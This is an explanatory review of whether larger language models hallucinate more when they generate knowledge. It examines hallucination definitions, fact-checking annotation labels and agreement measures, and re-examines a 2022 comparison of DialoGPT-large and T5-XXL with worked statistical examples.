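# Do Larger Language Models Hallucinate More When They Generate Knowledge? Evidence from Human Checks of Verifiability

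## Background: generated knowledge, hallucination and model size

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Their output is usually fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. Developers have kept building larger models because size tends to improve performance on most tasks. It is harder to establish whether larger models also hallucinate less, because researchers count hallucinations in different ways and models of different sizes usually differ in other respects too.

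### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule selects one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

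Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in a language model's computation, and "model size" means the number of parameters. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text.

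This procedure does not store facts as separate entries. A model may complete "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in" with the right date because similar sentences in the training text changed many of its parameters. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) point out in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. The decoding rule selects a token either way, so when the model has not learned the fact, the text continues with something that looks right.

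A pre-trained model does little besides predict text, so developers tune it for a task. Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the task and updates all the weights. Prefix-tuning keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only a small set of extra parameters placed before the model's input.

A model's output also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial texts with every possible token at each step and keeps the highest-scoring results. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling (also called top-p) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. According to *Superposed Decoding* (2024), nucleus sampling had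 become the standard, though greedy decoding was still favoured for short answers to questions.

### Writing knowledge instead of looking it up

The usual way to supply a language model with facts is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, and passes the best matches to the model. In knowledge generation, the model writes the factual statements itself from what it learned in training, without consulting documents.

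The idea grew out of tests of how much models had memorised. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned known facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked how highly each model ranked the missing word. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer then asked T5, a family of Google models, whole questions, and compared this to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the 220-million-parameter version answered 29.1% correctly and the 11-billion-parameter version 50.1%. They warned that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

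Liu, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation*, noted that retrieval cannot help with topics outside its database, and that enlarging the database makes an irrelevant document more likely to outrank the right one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation*, added that such databases take a lot of time and money to build and maintain. Both groups worked on dialogue, using models that read a conversation and wrote a relevant piece of knowledge that a later step could use for the next reply.

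Some of the most encouraging results came from question answering. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write a background document on a question and then use it to answer the question. On WebQuestions, a collection of questions from web searches, the model's answers matched an accepted one 18.6% of the time with no document, 20.4% with documents from Google and 24.6% with its own. On Natural Questions, another collection, its own documents (28.0%) worked about as well as Google's (28.8%) and much better than none (20.9%).

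These scores measure only the final answer. A background document can contain several false sentences and still lead to the right name or date. Such errors matter more in dialogue, because the false sentence may itself reach the user. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) found in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* that retrieval cut hallucinated responses by more than 60%. Anyone who wanted to replace search with generated text therefore had to check the generated sentences one by one.

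### False claims and unresolved claims

A checker assesses generated text one claim at a time, where a claim is a single checkable factual statement. The checker judges each claim true or false, or leaves it unresolved after finding nothing that settles it. Definitions of hallucination differ on whether unresolved claims count.

Li and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible statements with factual errors, so an unresolved claim would not count as one until somebody shows the error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They label each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated source of truth, and they count an output as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false. In one of their examples, a model has access to a document saying that the fictional country of Freedonia has no real capital, but it names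 one and adds that two million people live there. Liu, Gangal and colleagues label the capital false and the population unknown.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts it as hallucination when a model presents unverifiable information as fact. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, and they treat correctness about the world separately, as factuality. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination under their definition, because it is consistent with the model's training data and input.

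The choice of definition affects the conclusion. If a larger model writes more unresolved claims, its hallucination rate is higher under the survey's definition. Under the definition of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, we can't tell whether the rate is higher until someone finds out how many of those claims are false. The claims might be inventions, or they might be true statements about obscure subjects that a search engine covers badly. A model with more memorised facts could plausibly produce more of those true statements.

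The phrase "cannot be verified" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means that the output contains no checkable fact, as in Li and colleagues' example "The food is delicious". It can also mean that the output contains a checkable fact but the checker found no evidence about it. Their example here is a sentence listing the members of a band's first stable line-up, with nicknames and instruments, which their annotators could not verify but someone with the right records could.

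Only the sentence about the band could be a hallucination. A remark about tasty food may be useless as knowledge, but it is not a false claim. Some studies remove such remarks before scoring. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) is one of them, and gives the example "I like eating apples!" The disputed 2022 finding concerns checkable claims for which annotators found no evidence and which common sense could not settle.

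Lee and colleagues also use a measure that does not separate false claims from unresolved ones. It counts a name in the generated text as hallucinated if the name does not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, so a correct name that the article omits counts as an error, just as an invented one does. The measure is still useful, since it correlated well with one expert's factual judgements (a coefficient of −0.77, where −1 would be perfect agreement).

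### Why size is hard to isolate

If a large model writes more doubtful claims than a small one, size is one possible reason. The large model may also have used more computing power in training, or the two may differ in their training text, tuning or decoding rule.

Using different decoding rules for two models can reverse which one appears to hallucinate more. Lee and colleagues tested five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of hallucinated names fell from 63.7% to 33.3% with nucleus sampling and from 48.6% to 20.9% with greedy decoding. But the smallest model with greedy decoding had a lower share (48.6%) than a model ten times its size with nucleus sampling (52.4%). Comparing only those two results would suggest that larger models hallucinate more. Greedy decoding reduced the share of hallucinated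 names but also made the text far more repetitive.

Models from different developers have further differences besides size. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often 35 models invented answers to questions about things not in the supplied documents. At the shortest document length, and under each model's most favourable settings, GLM 4.5 invented answers 1.2% of the time and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did so 26.5% of the time. Answering from documents is a different task from generating knowledge, but a gap that large between model families could easily hide an effect of size.

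It therefore makes sense to compare models within one family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built with a similar design and training method. Even within a family, though, training can differ by size. Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, all Qwen3 models share a pre-training collection of about 36 trillion tokens, but the smaller models then learn from the outputs of larger ones, while the largest go through longer tuning. A difference between a small and a large Qwen3 model may therefore come from the tuning rather than from size.

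*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that nobody could fulfil, including some that involved plausible-sounding software packages that do not exist. Across all models, the hallucination rate on these fake packages fell from 0.88 in the smallest size group to 0.61 in the largest. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were built the same way and differ mainly in size, had almost the same rate, 0.79 for the smaller and 0.80 for the larger. This is only one pair, but it suggests that part of the overall trend came from something other than the number of parameters.

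Researchers can compare model sizes with the tightest control when they build models for that purpose. *Pythia* (2023), for example, is a suite of models of many sizes that share one architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order.

### Three questions about size

"Do larger models hallucinate more?" can mean any of the following:

- Does the share of false claims rise with size?
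- Does the share of unresolved claims rise with size?
- Does the total number of false claims rise with size?

The answers can differ for the same pair of models. In the invented example below, the larger model writes twice as much as the smaller one. "Refuted" means a checker found evidence against the claim.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| Supported | 14 (70%) | 28 (70%) |
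| Refuted | 4 (20%) | 6 (15%) |
| Unresolved | 2 (10%) | 6 (15%) |

With the larger model, the share of claims known to be false falls, but the share of unresolved claims and the number of false claims a reader will meet both rise. Factual precision, the share of checked claims that are supported, stays at 70%. These figures don't show which model is more truthful. If every unresolved claim were true, 20% of the smaller model's claims would be false, compared with 15% of the larger model's. If every unresolved claim were false, 30% of each model's claims would be false.

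Abstention, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know, complicates the shares further, because a researcher has to decide what to divide by. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to a range of models and sorted the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). They define two measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
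- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it fails to answer correctly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, compared with 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. Haiku made fewer errors because it answered less often. Its answers were no more reliable, since among those that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about 58% were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.

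In an appendix to a 2022 paper, Li and colleagues reported that T5 with 11 billion parameters was more likely than a smaller dialogue model to write claims that were hard to verify, and suggested that this "might indicate a higher risk of hallucination" in larger models. In most later tests, larger models were more accurate overall, but there are exceptions. On *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested did markedly worse than mid-sized ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that errors within a single response build up faster in bigger models.

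## How annotators score relatedness, verifiability and support

Li and colleagues counted the individual outputs that annotators had labeled hard to verify, and reported more such claims from the larger model. An annotator gives this label after looking for evidence and finding none, so it depends on the claim and also on which sources the annotators used, how long they looked and how strictly they read what they found.

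### The labels as a series of decisions

Li and colleagues took conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of dialogues between someone who can read Wikipedia articles and someone who wants to learn about the topic. A model wrote one piece of knowledge for each conversation. Three trained annotators then judged 100 random outputs on topics that had appeared in the tuning data and 100 on topics that had not. The labels amount to the following decisions:

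1. Does the output discuss facts that bear on the conversation? If so it is *related*, otherwise *unrelated*.
2. Does it contain a fact that someone could check? If so it is *verifiable*, otherwise *non-verifiable*, and a non-verifiable output needs no fact-checking.
3. What does the evidence show? The output is *supported* if evidence confirms it, *refuted* if evidence contradicts it, and *not enough information* (NEI) if the annotator finds nothing that settles it.
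4. If it is supported, how many pieces of evidence did that take? One makes it *explicit supported*, and several make it *implicit supported*.
5. If it is NEI, does common sense help? The output is *reasonable NEI* if it matches common sense, *unreasonable NEI* if it contradicts common sense, and *hard NEI* if common sense does not apply.

The annotators used search engines to look for trustworthy evidence, and a majority vote decided each label. The remark about larger models concerns the last label, hard NEI.

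An output can be related and verifiable but still false, because the verifiable label requires only that annotators can check the statement. An appendix gives an example of each label, and its example of a verifiable output wrongly describes American football as a game played with a spherical ball.

Relatedness can be a matter of opinion. In one example, one speaker mentions loving "the hunting game", the other asks what that is, and the model writes that hunting is the practice of killing or trapping animals. Li and colleagues call this output unrelated, presumably because the question was about a game. Another reader might call it related but unhelpful.

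Whether an annotator marks support as explicit or implicit depends partly on which page they open. The example of implicit support is a sentence about the television series *The Walking Dead* that gives its genre, developer, network and the three creators of the original comic. An annotator who found these facts on separate pages would choose "implicit", but an encyclopedia could easily put them all in one sentence. This matters because Li and colleagues treat implicit support as a sign that a model combines scattered facts instead of repeating a document.

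### Where the fact-checking labels come from

The three main fact-checking labels predate the study. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used them for 185,445 claims meant for training and testing automatic fact-checkers. Annotators first wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping names. In a separate step, annotators who could not see the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo".

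NotEnoughInfo was meant for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle, but the annotators had less information than that. The program showed them the introduction of the main article and of the articles it linked to, and they could add the introductions of other articles. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

To find out what this short search missed, Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for 1% of the data. The regular annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. Much of the missing evidence was redundant, so missing it did not necessarily make a label wrong. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly about particular films. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, only four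 had the wrong label.

The annotators' evidence was still incomplete. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that, for a competition based on the data, the organisers reviewed evidence that the competing programs had found and the annotators had missed, and added it to the test set. A short search is also more likely to succeed on these claims than on a language model's output, because each claim covered a single fact and was written from a Wikipedia sentence, so the annotators knew which article to open. A model's sentence may combine many facts and have no source page.

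In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the same three labels to 22,245 conversational replies based on Wizard of Wikipedia. People often express opinions or talk about themselves in conversation, so the annotators first had to decide whether a reply contained anything to check. For example, if someone asks whether you have ever been to Ireland, the reply "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable. A reply that places Ireland in the North Atlantic is supported, and one that places it in the North Pacific is refuted. A reply calling it the most popular tourist destination in Europe is NEI, because the available evidence does not settle whether that is true.

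Li and colleagues adapted most of their fact-checking labels from this scheme. They added the split between explicit and implicit support and changed the use of NEI. DialFact automatically gives non-verifiable replies the NEI label too, but Li and colleagues keep non-verifiable outputs out of NEI. DialFact's test set has 2,546 NEI replies that contain a factual claim and another 1,389 that are merely personal, so a total combining them would be a poor measure of false claims.

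They also changed NEI by using common sense to sort the claims. Thorne and colleagues had told annotators to apply common-sense reasoning to the evidence but not their own knowledge of the world. Under that rule, "Shakira is Canadian" is NEI even if the annotator finds a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, because a person can have two citizenships. Only more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied Shakira citizenship, would refute the claim.

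DialFact's annotators had much more freedom to refute a reply. Their instructions told them to mark it as refuted "if even a small part of the response is incorrect". In one of the examples, a reply says that the roots of jazz include American music traditions such as blues and ragtime. Gupta and colleagues count it as refuted because the evidence describes the traditions as "African-American". Li and colleagues' definition requires evidence that contradicts the factual information in the output, but does not specify how much of the output has to be wrong.

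Gupta and colleagues observed that workers confused "refuted" with NEI despite clear rules, and sometimes chose NEI because they had missed a passage on Wikipedia that contradicted the claim. They therefore ran an additional test of automatic fact-checkers with the two labels merged into "not supported". If one model's claims receive more NEI labels than another's, the difference may include false claims that the annotators failed to catch.

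### Measuring agreement

Annotators who label the same outputs will agree on some of them by luck. Fleiss' kappa (κ) measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label for a claim, averaged over all claims. Three annotators form three pairs, so a claim scores 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if all differ. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as the sum of the squared shares of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

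In this invented example, three annotators label five claims:

| Claim | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all labels | 8/15 | 2/15 | 5/15 | |

- P = (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 5 = 0.733
- Pₑ = (8/15)² + (2/15)² + (5/15)² = 0.413
- κ = (0.733 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.55

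The choice of categories affects kappa. If we merge "refuted" and NEI into "not supported", the annotators' labels for claim D match, and kappa rises to 0.73 even though no annotator has changed their judgment.

The annotators agreed almost completely on what was related to the conversation, and fairly well on the other labels. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 1 for relatedness and 0.698 for the remaining labels for the smaller dialogue model, DialoGPT-large, and 0.922 and 0.726 for T5 with 11 billion parameters.

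These values are typical for such work. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label 7,506 claims and obtained a kappa of 0.684. Gupta and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and obtained 0.68 for human-written replies and 0.58 for machine-generated ones. Agreement on whether a reply was verifiable at all was lower, at 0.49. One difficulty was that some workers might read the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time as an opinion and others as a statement of fact.

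However, the values of 0.698 and 0.726 cover verifiability and fact-checking together. Li and colleagues combined the two because fact-checking subdivides the verifiable outputs, and they report no separate kappa for hard NEI. The annotators could have agreed well on supported claims, which were the majority, and much less well on hard NEI, the label behind the remark about larger models.

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. In the example, all three chose NEI for claim E, which counts as perfect agreement, but they could all have missed the answer if each had typed the same words into the same search engine and stopped after the first page of results.

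### Checking the examples again

Readers can repeat a few of the searches using the appendix by Li and colleagues. One output begins "Bowling is an Olympic sport" and adds that people of all ages and levels of society play it. The annotators labelled this output "reasonable NEI", meaning they found no evidence but it matched common sense.

Evidence on this claim is easy to find. Bowling appeared at the 1988 Summer Olympics in Seoul as an exhibition sport, with 24 competitors on a single day, and has not returned. It has never been a regular Olympic medal sport, so the claim is false in its ordinary sense. NEI is for cases where there is no evidence, so it would not apply even if someone defended the claim by pointing to 1988, since they would be arguing about how to read the evidence.

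Common sense misled the annotators when they marked a false claim about bowling in the Olympics as reasonable. Bowling is a popular competitive sport, so it sounds like something the Olympics would include. Li and colleagues present such common-sense claims as an advantage of large models, because people rarely write this information down. The bowling example suggests that some of these claims are plausible errors.

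The example of hard NEI is a sentence about a band's first stable line-up. It lists Michael "Mike D" Diamond on vocals and drums, Adam "MCA" Yauch on vocals and bass, and Adam "The Dope Man" Horovitz on vocals and guitar. The surnames and instruments match the main line-up of the Beastie Boys, but Horovitz's stage name is Ad-Rock. "First stable line-up" is also debatable, because the band started in 1981 with John Berry on guitar and Kate Schellenbach on drums, and Schellenbach stayed until 1984.

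The sentence never names the band, which may have made it harder to look up. This problem is common in dialogue. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which studies automatic fact-checking using DialFact, found that 44.3% of the test claims contain a pronoun such as "it" or "they". It also notes that unclear references interfere with the search for evidence.

A longer search would have settled most of the sentence about the Beastie Boys, but the label would still depend on the instructions. Under DialFact's rule, one wrong nickname refutes the whole sentence. A cautious annotator following the reasoning about Shakira might instead choose NEI, because a musician can have two nicknames.

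These were the only two NEI examples from real model output. Li and colleagues wrote the example of unreasonable NEI, "The sky is pale green", themselves because no such claim had turned up in the outputs they sampled from. Both real examples contain a mistake that a short search reveals, so the annotators sometimes stopped looking too early, but two examples are too few to estimate how often.

The annotators may also have marked correct outputs as refuted. The example of a refuted output begins "The dog was the first species to be domesticated", which is the usual view. In the same study, another dialogue system, which selects its facts from Wikipedia passages, produced almost the same sentence. Li and colleagues do not say what evidence refuted the example.

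### When to stop searching

Li and colleagues give no rule for how long an annotator should search before choosing NEI. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, where annotators labelled sentences to test MIND, a program that detects hallucinations from a language model's internal activity. The annotators searched Wikipedia first and then Google, and marked a sentence "Unverifiable" if neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed it.

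This rule can give the wrong answer, since the evidence may be beyond the 20th result or in a library. But it gives the label a definite meaning and makes it comparable between models, as long as the annotators follow the rule. It would very probably have caught the claim about bowling.

Su and colleagues also had two people annotate every sentence and kept only the data on which both agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the sentences that people found hardest to judge, so a dataset built this way is less suited to measuring how often a model writes doubtful claims.

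Annotators agree much more when a verified answer is already available. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic. The data include answers from 17 language models to 827 questions, each with a verified reference answer and supporting evidence. Two annotators labelled the models' answers as hallucinated or not. Cohen's kappa, a version of the measure for two annotators, ranged from 0.940 to 0.977 across the models.

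When asked in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, a model answered 1945. An annotator without the reference answer might find that date in a biography and accept it. According to the reference answer, Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so the annotators could see at once that the model had not corrected the false assumption in the question.

The simpler labels probably account for some of the higher agreement. In a second dataset from the competition, the annotators also had reference answers, and kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. Agreement fell as the categories became finer, but even the lowest value was above those that Li and colleagues report for fact-checking, which suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. In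 knowledge generation, there is no reference answer to give annotators because nobody knows in advance what the model will write.

### Unresolved claims in human writing

If NEI labels measured hallucination well, careful human writing should receive few of them. *OARelatedWork* (Docekal, Fajcik and Smrz, 2024) provides a way to check this. For 40 scientific papers, it compares the human-written "related work" section, which summarises earlier research, with one written by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and one by PRIMERA, a much smaller model built for summarising several documents.

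The annotators judged 408 statements from these sections. They could use only the paper and the papers it cites, and they marked a statement as unverifiable if it was ambiguous, made no sense or lacked evidence in those papers. Agreement on the statements was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62.

In the first round they marked 41.3% of the human authors' statements as unverifiable. Docekal and colleagues then gave the disputed cases to a new annotator, who could see the earlier labels and the evidence that an AI model had suggested. The results changed a great deal:

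| Writer | Unverifiable, first round | Unverifiable, after review | False, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 41.3% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| PRIMERA | 22.9% | 5.0% | 30.7% |

The share of unverifiable human statements fell by more than half between the two rounds, although the text was the same. Docekal and colleagues think the first annotators missed evidence because they had to search through so much text. But a single person made the decisions in the review and may have trusted the AI model's suggestions too readily.

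The three writers rank very differently in the last two columns. PRIMERA had the fewest unverifiable statements but by far the most false ones, while the human authors had the most unverifiable statements and few false ones. An unverifiable statement is therefore not the same as a hallucination, and using the unverifiable share to measure hallucination would have made PRIMERA look like the most truthful of the three.

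Docekal and colleagues also looked into why 23 of the 121 human statements remained unverifiable. In seven cases, the section did not cite the relevant source. In six, the software that converted the papers into text had introduced an error. The other ten statements made claims that the available papers did not back up. Those ten may still be true, since researchers know things about their field that are not in the few papers they cite.

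In a further experiment, an AI model checked the statements using only selected extracts instead of the full papers. The share of human-written statements judged unverifiable rose from 19% to 45%, while the share for PRIMERA, which mostly copies its wording from the sources, rose from 4.3% to 7.9%. Docekal and colleagues suggest that human authors draw on information from all over a document, so a short extract rarely contains everything needed to confirm what they write. A language model that combines facts from many places could receive NEI labels for the same reason, even when its claims are true.

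## The 2022 comparison of a small and a large model

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a large model's text could help a dialogue system choose its facts, so they had people check the output of one model, DialoGPT-large. They then repeated the check with the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 (T5-XXL) and described the results in a seven-sentence appendix, which includes the remark about larger models.

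### The task

Wizard of Wikipedia covers 1,365 topics, with 18,340 dialogues for training, 1,948 for validation and 1,933 for testing. For each reply by the speaker who can read Wikipedia, the dataset records the sentence of knowledge that speaker used. Li and colleagues tuned models to produce that sentence from the conversation so far. In the test, the models had to write such a sentence without consulting any source.

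For each model, the annotators judged 100 outputs on "seen" topics (those in the tuning data) and 100 on "unseen" ones. The unseen topics are the better test of what a model learned in pre-training, because it can learn facts about the seen topics during tuning.

### Results for the two models

Li and colleagues chose DialoGPT-large for the main check because it had the best average score on an automatic measure. About 90% of its outputs were related to the conversation, and all of them contained a checkable fact. Most were supported and about 10% were refuted. More than half of the supported outputs needed several pieces of evidence. Depending on the test set, 39% to 57% of the NEI claims matched common sense. No sampled claim contradicted common sense, so the other 43% to 61% were presumably hard NEI.

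T5-XXL stayed relevant to the conversation more reliably on unseen topics. A few of its outputs contained no checkable fact, which Li and colleagues attributed to a slightly less effective tuning method. Its claims were also more often hard to verify, which the researchers wrote "might indicate a higher risk of hallucination when using larger models". The two models performed similarly on the other measures.

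| | DialoGPT-large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 11 billion |
| Pre-training text | Dialogue | Web documents |
| Tuning | Fine-tuning (all weights) | Prefix-tuning (weights frozen) |
| Decoding | Top-k sampling, k = 10 | Beam search, 10 candidates |
| Related outputs | About 90% | More on unseen topics |
| Verifiable outputs | All | All but a few |
| Refuted outputs | About 10% | Similar |
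| Hard NEI | 43–61% of NEI claims | More |

The T5-XXL results appear in bar charts, and the text does not give their values, so readers can tell that hard NEI claims were more common but not by how much.

The share of claims that human checkers refuted is the study's most direct measure of false claims, and it was similar for the two models. The argument that the larger model has a higher risk of hallucinating therefore depends entirely on claims that nobody had shown to be false.

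### A share of the NEI claims only

The chart behind the remark divides up only the NEI claims, so it shows what kinds of NEI claim a model wrote and not how many. In this invented example, two different larger models would produce the same bar in that chart:

| Per 100 outputs | Smaller model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEI claims | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Hard NEI claims | 10 | 14 | 7 |
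| Hard share of NEI claims | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Hard share of all outputs | 10% | 14% | 7% |

A user would meet more hard-to-verify claims with model A than with the smaller model, and fewer with model B. The statement that other measures were similar is some evidence for model A, since the total share of NEI claims was presumably one of those measures. But "similar" could include a difference of several claims per hundred, which is about the size of the effect in question.

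Even if T5-XXL resembled model A, the total number of claims without evidence would be the same, but four claims per hundred would have moved from "matches common sense" to "common sense does not apply". That would raise the risk of hallucination only if hard NEI claims are false more often than reasonable ones. They may well be, but nobody checked, and the false claim about bowling in the Olympics was in the reasonable group.

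The figure of 20 NEI claims is a realistic guess. If the 39% is a rounded share of a single test set, that set had at least 18 NEI claims, because no smaller number of claims gives a share that rounds to 39%. Supported claims were the majority and about 10% were refuted, so the set can't have had many more than 40 NEI claims.

### Could the difference be chance?

With so few NEI claims, a sizeable difference can easily arise by luck. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. Suppose the smaller model wrote 10 hard claims among 20 NEI claims and the larger model wrote 14 among 20, as in the example. Together they wrote 40 NEI claims, 24 of them hard. The test assumes that the choice of model makes no difference, deals the 40 claims at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the probability that one particular group receives k hard claims:

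P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 24 − k) / C(40, 24)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An even split of 12 and 12 has a probability of 0.252, and splits of 11 and 13 have a combined probability of 0.414. The remaining splits, which are all at least as uneven as 10 and 14, have a combined probability of 1 − 0.252 − 0.414, or about 0.33. A gap at least as large as the one between 50% and 70% in the chart would therefore appear about one time in three even if the models did not differ. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

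Counting hard claims as a share of all outputs (10 of 100 versus 14 of 100) makes the evidence even weaker (p = 0.51).

We can also calculate how many outputs a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a rise from 10% to 14%:

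n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1204) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,031

So the annotators would have had to check roughly 1,000 claims from each model. With 100 claims per model, a study would detect such a rise only about 14% of the time. Combining the seen and unseen topics gives 200 claims per model and raises the detection rate to about 23%.

The real difference may have been larger than in the example. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 outputs per model, the number Li and colleagues had across both test sets. They report no significance test, so readers can't tell which case applies. These calculations also treat every label as correct, and doubtful labels would make a real difference harder to detect.

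### What differed besides size

The two models belong to different families and differed in pre-training text, tuning and decoding as well as in number of parameters, so even a reliable difference in their results would not show that size caused it.

A model pre-trained on a wide range of web pages may write more true but obscure details that annotators struggle to confirm. This could plausibly explain the result without any increase in falsehoods.

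The difference in decoding probably favoured T5-XXL, which used beam search. Lee and colleagues found fewer hallucinated names with greedy decoding than with sampling, and beam search resembles greedy decoding because it searches for probable text instead of drawing tokens at random. If beam search also reduces hallucination here, T5-XXL produced more hard-to-verify claims despite its decoding method.

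Comparing T5 models of several sizes would have removed most of these differences. Li and colleagues tuned five of them, but people checked the output of only the largest. For the others there is only the automatic measure, unigram F1, which compares the words of the output with those of the target sentence:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the output's words that also occur in the target, and R is the share of the target's words that also occur in the output. These are the scores on unseen topics:

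| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned | Prefix-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 0.1796 | 0.1720 |
| T5-base | 222 million | 0.1807 | 0.1735 |
| T5-large | 737 million | 0.1943 | 0.1579 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.2053 | 0.1808 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | not tested | 0.1874 |
| DialoGPT-large | 774 million | 0.1705 | 0.1613 |

A fine-tuned T5 with 50 times as many parameters scored only 0.0257 higher (0.2053 against 0.1796), and Li and colleagues say that large models "scale poorly" on this task. But the score does not measure truth. If the target were "Bowling is not an Olympic sport", the output "Bowling is an Olympic sport" would score 0.91, while a true and relevant sentence about another aspect of bowling could score close to zero. We therefore can't infer from the small gain whether larger T5 models wrote more or fewer false claims.

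The table helps explain why T5-XXL stayed on topic better. Fine-tuned T5-small scored higher on unseen topics than DialoGPT-large, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The advantage on unseen topics seems to come from the T5 family, probably from its pre-training on web text, and not mainly from size.

Prefix-tuning is another possible explanation for the better relatedness, but an unlikely one, because every pre-trained model in the 2022 study that was tested with both prefix-tuning and fine-tuning scored lower on unseen topics with prefix-tuning. Li and Liang (2021), who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning*, had found that it handled new topics better than fine-tuning when GPT-2, an OpenAI model, turned tables of facts into sentences. On categories absent from the tuning data, the 345-million-parameter version scored 45.6 with prefix-tuning and 27.7 with fine-tuning on BLEU,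 a measure of overlap with human-written text. The gap was smaller for the larger version, which scored 47.7 with prefix-tuning and 43.1 with fine-tuning.

### Tuning on facts a model does not know

The tuning method could still affect how often a model hallucinates. Many target sentences in Wizard of Wikipedia must contain facts that a given model did not learn in pre-training. Tuning on these sentences trains the model to state things it has no basis for, and researchers had long suspected that this encourages it to make things up.

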